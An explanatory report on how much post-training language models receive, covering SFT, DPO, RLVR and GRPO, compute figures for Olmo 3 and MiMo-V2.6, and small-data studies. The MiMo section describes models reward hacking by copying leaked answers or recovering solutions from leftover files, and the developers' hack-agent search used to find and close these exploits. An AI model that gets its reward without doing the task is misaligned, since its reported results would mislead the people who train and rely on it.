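# Why so much post-training is applied to base models: fine-tuning data, preference comparisons and reinforcement learning episodes

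## What is post-training, and how is its amount measured?

Post-training is all the training a language model receives after pretraining, the first phase, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens of text. Post-training turns a model that continues text into one that answers questions, follows instructions and works through problems. The main methods are supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

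It is unclear how much post-training a model needs. Researchers have changed a model's behaviour markedly with about a thousand example responses, and have raised mathematics scores with reinforcement learning on a single problem. Yet developers use hundreds of thousands of examples and comparisons, and millions of reinforcement learning attempts. Much of that training may be wasted, or it may have benefits that a visible change in behaviour does not capture. The amount is also hard to judge because the same training run can look tiny or enormous depending on the unit used.

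### What a base model does with a question

A base model has been trained only to predict the next token, not to act as an assistant. If the prompt is "How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt?", it may well continue with "How do I get candle wax out of a tablecloth?", because many web pages list such questions one after another. An assistant would advise blotting the stain, rinsing it in cold water and washing the shirt soon. That advice very probably appeared in the base model's pretraining text, and the model might produce it if the prompt looked like the start of an article on laundry.

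*An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) compares real outputs from a base model and a post-trained model. Given the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was", the base version of Llama 3.1 405B continues with George W. Bush, then mentions the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, the post-trained model, names Bush, adds his dates in office and stops. Cases like this motivate the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that nearly all of a model's knowledge and ability comes from pretraining and that post-training mainly selects a format and style.

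### The stages, and what one training item is

Many developers now add mid-training, a late stage of next-token prediction on selected data, between pretraining and post-training. The term is recent, and *OctoThinker* (2025) says it reportedly comes from an OpenAI job description of mid-2024. There is no standard definition, but *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses a working one, in which the data are more specialised than pretraining data, still include some general text, and fall between the pretraining and post-training sets in size. The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model's weights, falls to near zero during this stage, according to *ReMiT* (2026). *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the purpose as improving mathematics, coding, reasoning and handling of long texts without losing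 general competence. Each training item is a document, and every token in it is a prediction target.

Mid-training data often include text formatted as instructions, so a "base model" may already have been trained to answer questions before post-training begins. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that the Qwen2.5-Math base models answer mathematics questions with high accuracy even without a prompt template, and hypothesizes that their pretraining data contained questions joined to their answers. A small post-training set that greatly improves such a model may not do the same for another.

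In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the model learns to reproduce example responses. One item is a prompt x with a response y that a person or another model wrote, and training lowers the loss

L = − Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎)

where π is the probability that the model gives to each token of the response, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The signal is dense, in that a response of 300 tokens supplies 300 targets. It is also indiscriminate. As Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, point out, every token of the example receives the same weight, whatever its quality. Nor does a good response on its own show the model which other responses would have been bad.

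Preference tuning supplies that missing contrast. Here one item is a comparison, a judgement that one response to a prompt is better than another. The judge was originally a person, though Lambert notes that much of the feedback now comes from AI systems. However long the two responses are, the judgement itself carries at most one bit of information. To learn from it, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which every response has a hidden score r and the probability that A beats B is

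P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

with σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of three points gives 95%. Only the difference between the scores enters the formula, so comparisons on one prompt cannot establish an absolute level of quality.

A reward model is a network that developers fit to many comparisons, adjusting it until the winning responses become as probable as possible under this formula. It can then score any response, including responses that no judge has seen. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training maximises

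average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is a reference model, normally the model as it stood after SFT, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model has moved from the reference. It is the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over responses from the new model. The result is zero if the two models assign identical probabilities. If the new model gives each of its responses twice the probability the reference did, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. Exchanging the two models generally changes the value, so the divergence is not a true distance. The coefficient β sets how strongly moving away from the reference is penalized. The penalty is useful because a reward model is accurate only for responses fairly similar to those in its training comparisons.

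Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can do without the separate reward model. For any reward, the objective above has a known best solution, in which the probability of each response equals its reference probability times exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that equation for r gives β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The extra term cancels when one response's score is subtracted from the other's, and the Bradley-Terry formula becomes a loss on the language model itself:

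L = − log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

where y_w is the winning response and y_l the losing one. This is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. Its updates push up the probability of the winner and push down that of the loser, with most force on the pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

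Standard DPO is offline, meaning that it learns from a fixed set of pairs, which may come from an older version of the model or from a different model. Training is on-policy when it uses responses that the current model has just produced. Wang and colleagues use the term slightly more broadly, to include methods that make several updates on one fresh batch. The difference affects cost because a developer can buy offline comparisons once and reuse them, whereas on-policy responses go out of date as the model changes.

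Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer or the outcome. *Tulu 3* (Lambert et al., 2024) introduced the name. Each item is a prompt with a way to check the response. The model makes attempts at the prompt, and each complete attempt, with its final score, is called an episode or rollout. A typical rule, used in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gives a reward of 1 if the response contains the correct final answer and 0 otherwise. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) summarises the stages by saying that SFT teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and RLVR teaches judgement against a program.

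A reward of 1 means little on a problem that the model nearly always solves, so the reward needs a baseline. Shao and colleagues, in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of episodes for the same prompt and takes the group's average reward as the baseline. In its simplest form the advantage of episode i is

Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)

where G is the size of the group. Suppose the model makes four attempts at a problem and only one is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, their mean is 0.25, and the advantages are +0.75 for the correct attempt and −0.25 for each of the others. Training then makes the tokens of the correct attempt more probable and those of the failures less so. All the tokens of an episode share its advantage, so a pointless detour in the correct attempt gets the same encouragement as the decisive step. If all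 four attempts succeed, or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update, even though the developer has paid to generate it.

The original version in *DeepSeekMath* also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which would turn the example's advantages into about +1.73 and −0.58. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* criticises this division because it gives extra weight to problems that are almost always or almost never solved. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calculates that a small improvement at a success rate p is weighted by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 10 at 1%. Wang and colleagues report that some developers, including the makers of the open model Olmo 3, have since dropped the division. Many also drop the KL penalty in RLVR, reasoning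 that a checking program, unlike a reward model, does not lose accuracy when the model's responses change.

### Pass@k

Results in this field often come as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Chen and colleagues, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), estimate it by sampling n attempts, counting the c correct ones and computing

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

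where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. They then average over problems. With two correct attempts out of ten, pass@1 is 0.20 and pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. The obvious shortcut, 1 − (1 − 0.20)⁵, gives only 0.67, and Chen and colleagues showed that it consistently underestimates. The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent draws from the model, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses. Pass@1 and pass@k can move separately. A model that becomes more reliable on problems it already solved now and then will gain in pass@1, while its pass@k at a large k may hardly change.

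### Examples, comparisons, prompts, episodes, tokens and compute

The natural unit for SFT is the distinct example. Developers often train on the same set several times, so ten passes through 1,000 examples make 10,000 presentations but still count as 1,000 examples.

Preference comparisons are harder to count fairly. In the classic RLHF procedure that Wang and colleagues describe, people rank between four and nine responses to one prompt, and the developer breaks each ranking into pairs. Four responses yield six comparisons and nine yield 36. A dataset of 36,000 comparisons could therefore come from only 1,000 prompts, with each response appearing in eight comparisons. Because of this overlap, shuffling the pairs separately leads the reward model to overfit, so developers keep all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch.

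In reinforcement learning the gap between the units is much wider. A step is one round of sampling and updating, and

episodes = steps × prompts per step × group size

The number of distinct prompts does not appear in this identity at all. The invented runs below show how much difference that makes.

| Invented run | Distinct prompts | Steps | Prompts per step | Group size | Episodes | Episodes per distinct prompt |
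|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 500 | 128 (copies of one prompt) | 8 | 512,000 | 512,000 |
| B | 4,000 | 1,000 | 256 | 16 | 4,096,000 | 1,024 |
| C | 256,000 | 1,000 | 256 | 16 | 4,096,000 | 16 |

Run B uses 4,000 prompts, close to the 3,995 that Wang and colleagues give for the reasoning stage of Qwen 3. It returns to each prompt 64 times and makes 16 attempts on each visit, for a total of more than four million episodes. Run C has the same number of episodes but 64 times as many prompts. Repeating a prompt in run B differs somewhat from repeating an SFT example, because the model has changed between visits and its new attempts show what the current version gets right and wrong.

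*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Lambert's textbook, notes that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than earlier methods, because an episode's advantage depends entirely on the other episodes in its group. Published figures can leave the number of episodes per step unclear. *DeepSeekMath* reports 64 outputs per question and a training batch size of 1,024, which could mean 1,024 outputs from 16 questions or 1,024 questions with 65,536 outputs.

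Token counts measure how much text passes through the model, but two runs with equal token counts can provide very different amounts of feedback. If an episode in run B averages 5,000 tokens, the run generates about 20 billion tokens and yields about four million right-or-wrong scores, one per episode. An SFT set with 20 billion response tokens would supply 20 billion separate targets.

Compute, the total arithmetic that the hardware performs, grows with both the number of tokens and the size of the model. It also depends on the method. SFT processes responses that already exist, while on-policy reinforcement learning has to generate them first, and the classic form of RLHF keeps four models in memory at once. Compute is the one unit in which a developer can add the stages together, but it doesn't measure how varied the training problems are. Run A uses a single prompt but needs half a million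 episodes, so anyone who cites such a run as evidence that very little reinforcement learning is enough has to specify which quantity was small.

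## How much post-training do developers run?

Until about September 2024, developers typically used around 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates such figures from outside because large developers rarely publish them. The ratio began to change with reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, because extra reinforcement learning improved those models a great deal.

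Whether post-training now counts as large depends on the measure. It uses far fewer examples and tokens than pretraining. Its share of hardware time is much larger than its share of tokens, because the model must generate its own reinforcement learning episodes. Including trial runs raises that share further. None of these measures includes the work of building tasks and checking that their rewards are sound.

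The published accounts of two open models are detailed enough to show how much post-training their developers ran. The Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 3 with its data, code and training logs, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes them. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), by the LLM-Core team at the electronics company Xiaomi, describes a much larger reinforcement learning run.

| | Olmo 3 Think 32B | MiMo-V2.6-Pro |
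|---|---|---|
| Pretraining tokens | 5.5 trillion | 30 trillion |
| SFT examples | 2,253,916, used twice | a "short" stage |
| Preference comparisons | 200,000 | no separate stage |
| RL prompts | 104,869 distinct | 1,568 per step |
| RL steps | 750, later extended to 2,300 | about 30 (inferred) |
| RL episodes | 1.3 to 1.9 million (calculated) | about 750,000 (calculated) |
| Average tokens per episode | more than 10,000 | 110,000 to 150,000 |
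| Tokens in RL training batches | 18.7 billion | 81 to 111 billion (calculated) |
| Post-training share of final-run compute | about 9% of GPU-hours (calculated) | not reported |

The episode count for Olmo 3 is the number of tokens in its training batches divided by the average episode length, which Ettinger and colleagues give as more than 10,000 tokens in one place and 14,628 in another. The calculated figures for MiMo-V2.6-Pro assume that the run lasted 30 steps, because Xiaomi's published timeline of the run's interruptions covers 30 steps. Neither count includes episodes that the developers generated and then discarded.

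On these figures, reinforcement learning tokens were 0.2% to 0.4% of pretraining tokens for both models, although the two runs differ greatly in almost every other respect.

Some of the counts also overstate how varied the data are. A third of Olmo 3's SFT examples (752,997) are mathematics problems from one source, which repeats each prompt 16 times with different responses, so they contain only about 47,000 distinct prompts. Ettinger and colleagues created the 200,000 comparisons without a judge. For each prompt, they took the preferred response from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a Qwen 3 model with 0.6 billion, assuming the larger model's response would be better.

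### Olmo 3 32B Think

Olmo 3 comes in two sizes, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Each size has a Think version, which reasons at length before answering, and an Instruct version, which answers directly. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) audits the hardware time and energy used to develop the whole family. Its main unit is the GPU-hour, one graphics processor working for one hour.

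The base that the two 32B versions share took 1,120,912 GPU-hours, including 18,070 for SFT on reasoning examples. DPO and RLVR for the Think version took another 96,561. Counting that SFT as post-training brings the post-training total to 114,631 GPU-hours, or about 9% of the final runs behind the 32B Think model.

Nearly all of this GPU time went to reinforcement learning. DPO used 661 GPU-hours and RLVR used 95,900. One SFT run processed about 22.1 billion tokens in roughly 9,000 GPU-hours, whereas RLVR took more than ten times as many GPU-hours to train on 18.7 billion. RLVR needs more GPU time per token because the hardware can process all the tokens of a ready-made SFT response in parallel, but the model has to write an RLVR episode one token after another. Some episodes ran to the limit of 32,768 tokens.

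Morrison and colleagues calculate that producing episodes consumed 87% of the energy used for DPO and RLVR together. The processors that updated the model spent about three quarters of their time waiting for episodes. In one representative run, Ettinger and colleagues found that each step took 1,000 seconds on average, of which the update took 125.

These costs would have been higher without considerable engineering. Episodes vary widely in length, so a system that waits for the longest episode in a batch leaves processors idle. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that this could have wasted up to 54% of the generation compute, and they avoided it by starting a new episode whenever one finished. They also loaded new weights into the copies of the model that generate episodes without stopping them, which made generation up to four times faster.

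The amount of post-training a model needs depends on the behaviour the developer wants. The Instruct version's own SFT, DPO and RLVR used 7,128 GPU-hours at the 32B size, while the Think version's post-training used 17 times as much energy. Yet Instruct had the larger reinforcement learning dataset, with 171,950 prompts to Think's 104,869. Think wrote longer episodes and trained for more steps, so its RLVR batches contained 33 times as many tokens and it needed more hardware time.

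Ettinger and colleagues tested the 32B Think model after each stage. IFBench and IFEval test whether a model follows precise instructions, such as a required format. AIME 2025, OMEGA and MATH test mathematics, ZebraLogic uses logic puzzles, LiveCodeBench tests programming, PopQA tests factual recall, and AlpacaEval rates chat responses.

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After 750 RL steps | After 2,300 RL steps |
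|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| IFEval | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| OMEGA | 43.1 | 45.2 | 50.6 | 53.4 |
| ZebraLogic | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| MATH | 95.6 | 95.9 | 96.1 | 96.2 |
| PopQA | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| AlpacaEval | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

RLVR most clearly improved instruction following. Compared with the DPO model, the 750-step model scored 8.4 points higher on IFEval and 13.2 points higher on IFBench, and the longer run added another 20.5 points on IFBench. Repeated runs of IFEval typically varied by less than a point, so noise is unlikely to explain the gain. But part of the gain may be specific to the training tasks, because the reinforcement learning prompts included about 30,000 instruction-following tasks with constraints drawn from IFEval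 itself and from a training set built to accompany IFBench.

The published gains in complex reasoning vary more than Morrison and colleagues' summary of 5 to 6 points on OMEGA and ZebraLogic at both model sizes. At 32B, the ZebraLogic score rose by only 1.5 points between DPO and the 750-step model, and the gain reached 5.6 points only after 2,300 steps. The 7B model gained 5.9 points on ZebraLogic and 4.5 on OMEGA.

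Other scores hardly moved or got worse. MATH was already at 95.6 after SFT, which left little room for improvement. PopQA fell by about 6 points between DPO and the end of the longer run, and AlpacaEval lost all of its gain from DPO. DPO also improved some abilities with far less compute than RLVR. It raised LiveCodeBench by 6.1 points in 661 GPU-hours, compared with 1.6 points from the first 750 steps of RLVR. The GPU-hour figure for DPO is low partly because it excludes the compute used to produce the responses and to train the Qwen models that wrote them.

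These gains are hard to match exactly to GPU-hours because Morrison and colleagues do not specify whether their RLVR figure covers the 750-step model or the 2,300-step one. Ettinger and colleagues extended the run from 750 to 2,300 steps over 21 days on 224 GPUs. At 1,000 seconds a step, the reported 95,900 GPU-hours would cover about 1,540 steps on that hardware, close to the extension's 1,550. The figure may therefore leave out the first 750 steps, in which case post-training took somewhat more than 9%, though the match could be a coincidence. The developers stopped at 2,300 steps for lack of compute and report that performance had not fully levelled off.

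The figures so far describe only the final runs that produced released models. Morrison and colleagues also counted the experiments, failed runs and searches for good settings behind the whole Olmo 3 family, and found that this development work took 82.2% of all GPU-hours.

| Stage | Final runs (GPU-hours) | Development (GPU-hours) | Development share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1,284,762 | 2,789,689 | 68.5% |
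| Mid-training and data mixing | 62,183 | 2,418,870 | 97.5% |
| SFT | 21,293 | 278,342 | 92.9% |
| DPO | 1,947 | 65,322 | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 115,142 | 1,297,488 | 91.8% |
| Total | 1,485,329 | 6,849,711 | 82.2% |

SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning account for 9% of the GPU-hours in final runs across the model family, but 21% of all GPU-hours. For every GPU-hour in a final post-training run, the developers used about 12 on post-training experiments. Much of the post-training they run is therefore a search for the right recipe, and the released model never trains on the data from most of those runs.

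For the SFT stage of the 32B model, Ettinger and colleagues trained four candidates with different learning rates, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, or 9,216 GPU-hours. They merged two of the candidates into the final model, so the two they discarded used about as much compute as the two they kept. They say they have to find good settings by experiment because the theory of post-training, and of reinforcement learning in particular, is less developed than that of pretraining. To choose reinforcement learning data, for example, they trained separately on individual datasets and watched the test scores over the first 500 to 1,000 steps.

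Testing the candidates also takes a lot of compute, because a reasoning model writes thousands of tokens for each answer. Evaluation used between 10% and 20% of the compute budget during work on the 7B recipe. Post-training the first 32B Think model took about 9 of the 56 days between the start of training and the final evaluation, which is a larger share of the time than of the GPU-hours.

Morrison and colleagues had earlier put development at about half of total compute for a set of models whose pipeline focused on pretraining. They attribute the rise to 82% to the added stages, each with its own round of experiments. The added stages plausibly explain part of the rise, but the figures suggest they don't explain all of it, because the development share within pretraining alone was 68.5%. The total excludes about 4.9 million GPU-hours on a separate supercomputer, where the developers generated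 synthetic training data and filtered prompts. Those hours were on a different, less powerful kind of processor, so they can't simply be added to the total.

### MiMo-V2.6-Pro

Xiaomi's run involved fewer steps than Olmo 3's, but each step was far larger. MiMo-V2.6-Pro has 1.02 trillion parameters, with 42 billion active for each token. After pretraining, Xiaomi mid-trained it on data that included many records of agents at work, then ran a short SFT stage, followed by reinforcement learning on thousands of processors.

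Each training step used 1,568 prompts with 16 episodes per prompt, for a total of 25,088 episodes containing 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens. The episodes were long because most tasks required an agent to work inside a software environment, where it read files, ran commands, changed code and looked at the results. Coding made up 68% of the tasks, visual design 13%, general tool use 12%, cybersecurity 4% and following long contexts 3%. The training system discarded groups in which every episode had an advantage of zero, so the model had to generate more than 25,088 episodes to fill a batch.

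Xiaomi puts the cost of this reinforcement learning at $2.6 million. Generating episodes accounted for 43.8%, updating the model for 43.5%, and grading for 12.7%. If the run did last 30 steps, each step cost about $87,000 and each episode in a training batch about $3.45. By comparison, DPO and RLVR for Olmo 3 32B Think would cost about $193,000 at the $2 per GPU-hour that Ettinger and colleagues use.

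Grading is a substantial part of the work here because it involves more than running a test. For most of the coding tasks, a second agent examines all 16 attempts together, reads the code, runs further tests if needed and ranks the solutions that passed. Training then favours the better solutions over those that merely pass. This agent also sets the reward to zero if it confirms that an attempt copied a leaked answer.

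Over the run, the model's score on DeepSWE, a test of long software-engineering tasks, rose from 58.4 to 72.6. The score of the smaller MiMo-V2.6-Flash rose from 48.7 to 65.7 in a run that cost $0.9 million. Flash gained more points for about a third of the money, though its lower starting score left more room to improve.

There is some evidence that the improvement did not depend on the software used in training. An agent works through a harness, the program that passes it instructions and carries out its tool calls, and a model can learn habits that suit only one harness. Xiaomi tested its training method on three harnesses that it had kept out of training, and the average success rate on DeepSWE rose from about 50% to 66%.

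Xiaomi's plots of performance against cumulative cost within each run show that continued training helped, but not that the run had to be this large. A run with fewer prompts per step might have reached the same score at lower cost. Xiaomi says it used a large batch partly for practical reasons. Having more episodes lets both generation and training spread across more processors, and a large batch can mix many kinds of task in each update.

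Reinforcement learning also accounts for only part of the improvement over the previous model, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, which scored 19.0 on DeepSWE. The new model was already 39 points ahead before its reinforcement learning began, and the run added another 14. Changes to pretraining, mid-training and SFT must account for the first 39 points, but Xiaomi's figures do not show how much each contributed. After the run, Xiaomi trained the model on the judgements of several specialised teacher models to broaden its abilities, and the released version scores 71.9.

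The three cost items account for all of the $2.6 million, so that figure excludes the extensive work of building the tasks. Xiaomi created coding tasks from public code changes, its employees' own requests and existing programs. To find faulty tests, it had an agent attempt each task four times, while another agent checked whether the rewards matched the quality of the solutions. For tasks with a reference solution, it repeated the tests eight times to make sure the outcome was stable.

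Xiaomi then used a "hack agent" to look for ways to get the reward without doing the work, such as recovering a solution from leftover files. The agent found many exploits that Xiaomi had not seen in training, and Xiaomi repeated the search and repairs until the agent found no more. Errors in the tasks are harmful at this scale because a run with 25,088 episodes per step gives the model many chances to discover a flaw, and training then reinforces exploiting it. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that confirmed exploits stayed below 2% of episodes throughout the final run.

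### Closed developers

The available figures for the largest commercial models are mostly estimates. Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which would make it the first GPT model to use less than its predecessor. Epoch AI attributes this to OpenAI applying much more post-training to a smaller model.

To illustrate with round numbers, Epoch AI supposes that GPT-4.5 needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. It roughly estimates that new reasoning techniques allow a developer to cut pretraining tenfold without losing performance. Pretraining would then cost $20 million, and post-training's share of the total would rise from 1% to 9% even though its budget stayed at $2 million. Epoch AI cautions that the tenfold estimate is based on limited data and that the saving varies between benchmarks.

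Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI did not apply the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because it lacked the time and experimental compute, since each trial is slower and takes more compute on a larger model. It adds that OpenAI may also have lacked enough good post-training data. These reasons are Epoch AI's inferences, not statements by OpenAI.

Developers could scale up this kind of post-training quickly because it started as a small share of training compute. Epoch AI cites one estimate that they could increase it tenfold every four months. From 1% of pretraining compute, two such increases would bring it level with pretraining in eight months. After that, each increase would multiply the whole training budget, so Epoch AI did not expect the pace to last much more than a year.

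Although GPT-5's training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, Epoch AI thinks its development probably used more compute in total, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that final runs, including pretraining and post-training, accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. They also estimated shares of 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two Chinese developers that had disclosed their research compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

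These shares are broadly in line with the 18% that Morrison and colleagues measured for Olmo 3, although they recorded the hours of one model family, while Denain and Wu compared company accounts with the estimated cost of released models. Denain and Wu's estimates are sensitive to single items. About 40% of MiniMax's final-run cost comes from one video model whose compute they had to guess within a tenfold range, and without that model family the company's share drops to about 12%.

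Post-training also looks larger when measured in money or GPU-hours than in arithmetic performed. Denain and Wu assume that processors achieve 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pretraining and SFT but 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning (their appendix uses an even lower range). Post-training's 9% share of Olmo 3's GPU-hours would therefore be a smaller share of the model's total arithmetic, and it is not strictly comparable with Epoch AI's figure of 1% for earlier models.

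## How little training is enough to change behaviour?

Zhou, Liu and colleagues turned a base model into a usable assistant with 1,000 examples. In *LIMA* (2023), they proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that post-training mainly selects a format and style. If that is right, developers gain very little from adding examples once the model has learned the format.

Researchers have since changed models' behaviour with even less, using only a prompt, training on a single mathematics problem, or training only a handful of parameters. But several of the most striking results come from Alibaba's Qwen family of models, which improves under almost any training.

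### A thousand examples, or only a prompt

Zhou and colleagues made LIMA by fine-tuning the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 prompts and responses that they had chosen for quality and variety. They used no preference comparisons or reinforcement learning. Human judges rated LIMA's response equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, and in 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. This was remarkable for 1,000 examples in 2023, but the evaluation measured whether people liked the responses to fairly ordinary requests. People can like a well-organised response even when it doesn't show that the model can do anything difficult.

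Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), used no fine-tuning. Their method, URIAL, places a general instruction and three fixed example exchanges before the user's question. They also compared a base Llama 2 model with its post-trained version, token by token. The token produced by the post-trained model was the base model's top-ranked token at 77.7% of positions, and was outside the base model's top three at only 7.8%. Many of the tokens that differed were stylistic, such as transitions and safety warnings.

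The token comparison probably makes the two models look more alike than they are. At each position, the base model was predicting the next token of a response that the post-trained model had begun. A few different tokens near the start can determine the rest of a response, and the base model might never have produced them.

In early 2025 researchers extended the argument to reasoning. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with long worked solutions from one of Google's Gemini reasoning models. Its score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, and to 56.7% when they also forced the model to keep working longer at test time. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the same starting model on 817 examples and first reported a score of 57.1%.

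Both results show that a model that already knows the mathematics can learn long reasoning with little training. Neither shows that a base model needs only a thousand examples to reason well, because Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had already been through Alibaba's own post-training. The worked solutions in *s1* also came from a model whose developer had trained it to reason, so the 1,000 examples passed on the results of that developer's much larger post-training effort.

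### One problem, attempted more than a million times

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied RLVR to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small base model specialised in mathematics, using only one problem in each training run. The problem they studied most closely concerns the pressure of wind on a sail, which varies with the sail's area and the cube of the wind's speed. The solver has to find a constant from one set of measurements and then compute the cube root of 2,048.

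The problem is not hard, even for this model. Before any training, 57.8% of its attempts gave the answer 12.7, which is correct to one decimal place. The answer key has 12.8, so the training rewarded a slightly wrong answer.

Training on the sail problem raised the score on MATH500, a test of 500 competition-style problems, from 36.0% to 72.8% after 1,540 steps. Training on a geometry problem instead raised it to 73.6% after 2,000 steps, the same score as training on a set of 1,209 problems that included the geometry problem. The checkpoints were chosen for their best average score on the tests themselves, which somewhat inflates the results for all the trained models.

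Both runs still used a lot of reinforcement learning. Each step used 128 copies of the problem and eight attempts at each copy, or 1,024 episodes, so the sail run took about 1.6 million episodes and the geometry run about two million. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that training on one example saves no reinforcement learning compute and may need more. They found the two problems by training on all 1,209 for 500 steps and ranking them by how much the model's success rate on each had varied. The ranking mattered little, since 12 of the 14 problems they tried singly raised the best MATH500 score by 28 to 38 points. On the other two, the model almost never produced the answer in the key, in one case because the key was wrong and in the other because the problem was too difficult.

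The model reached nearly 100% on the training problem within 100 steps, yet its test scores kept rising for more than a thousand. This is odd because a group in which every attempt succeeds provides no reward signal. Wang and colleagues attribute the continued improvement to an extra term in the loss that rewards entropy, meaning a more even spread of probability over possible next tokens. They argue that it keeps the attempts varied, so the model still makes an occasional mistake, and one failure in a group restores the signal. Without the entropy term, the scores improved little after about step 150. Late in training, the model's attempts at the training problem turned into multilingual gibberish with the correct working mixed in, while its answers to test problems remained readable.

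Much of the improvement came from fixing the format of the output. The base model put a final answer in the required box in only 60% of its MATH500 responses. Around 40% ended in repetition, and some of those may never have reached an answer. Wang and colleagues therefore trained the model with a reward for any answer the checker could read, right or wrong. They also tried training with the entropy term and no reward, and prompting the model with the sail problem and a solution it had written itself.

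| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH500 | Average of six mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 36.0 | 17.6 |
| Sail problem in the prompt, no training | 59.0 | 25.5 |
| Entropy term only, 20 steps | 63.4 | 25.0 |
| Sail problem, reward for format only | 65.4 | 29.2 |
| Sail problem, reward for the keyed answer | 72.8 | 35.0 |
| 1,209 problems, reward for the keyed answers | 73.6 | 35.9 |

The format reward reproduces 29.4 of the 36.8 points gained on MATH500, or 80%, and about two thirds of the gain on the six-test average. Format accounts for a similar share of the gain from the larger training set. Wang and colleagues conclude that format explains a lot of the improvement but not all of it, which is consistent with the remaining 7.4 points on MATH500. They also used a second model to count correct answers anywhere in the response, boxed or not, and its count was almost the same as the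 usual checker's, so the untrained model was failing to produce correct answers rather than just leaving them unboxed.

The problem's content also had some effect. When Wang and colleagues reduced it to "calculate the cube root of 2,048", the MATH500 score reached only 65.4, no better than with the format reward. They suggest that the full problem requires several steps and so gives the model more varied reasoning to explore.

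### Thirteen trained numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, kept the training set at its usual size and shrank the part of the model that training could change. They built on low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices. Even the smallest LoRA for a model of eight billion parameters has about three million trainable numbers. Their method, TinyLoRA, uses

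W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

where U, Σ and V come from a standard decomposition of W into its strongest directions, and the matrices P are random and fixed. Training changes only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ. Many layers can share the same numbers, so the total can go down to one.

Training just 13 numbers (26 bytes) with GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 76% to 91%. Training 120 numbers raised it to 95%. At the same sizes, SFT reached only 83% and 84%. Morris and colleagues think SFT did worse because it has to fit every token of its examples, including incidental wording, and a tiny update has no room for the wording of thousands of solutions. In reinforcement learning, the useful information in an episode is its reward, which is at most one bit, so a tiny update can hold what matters.

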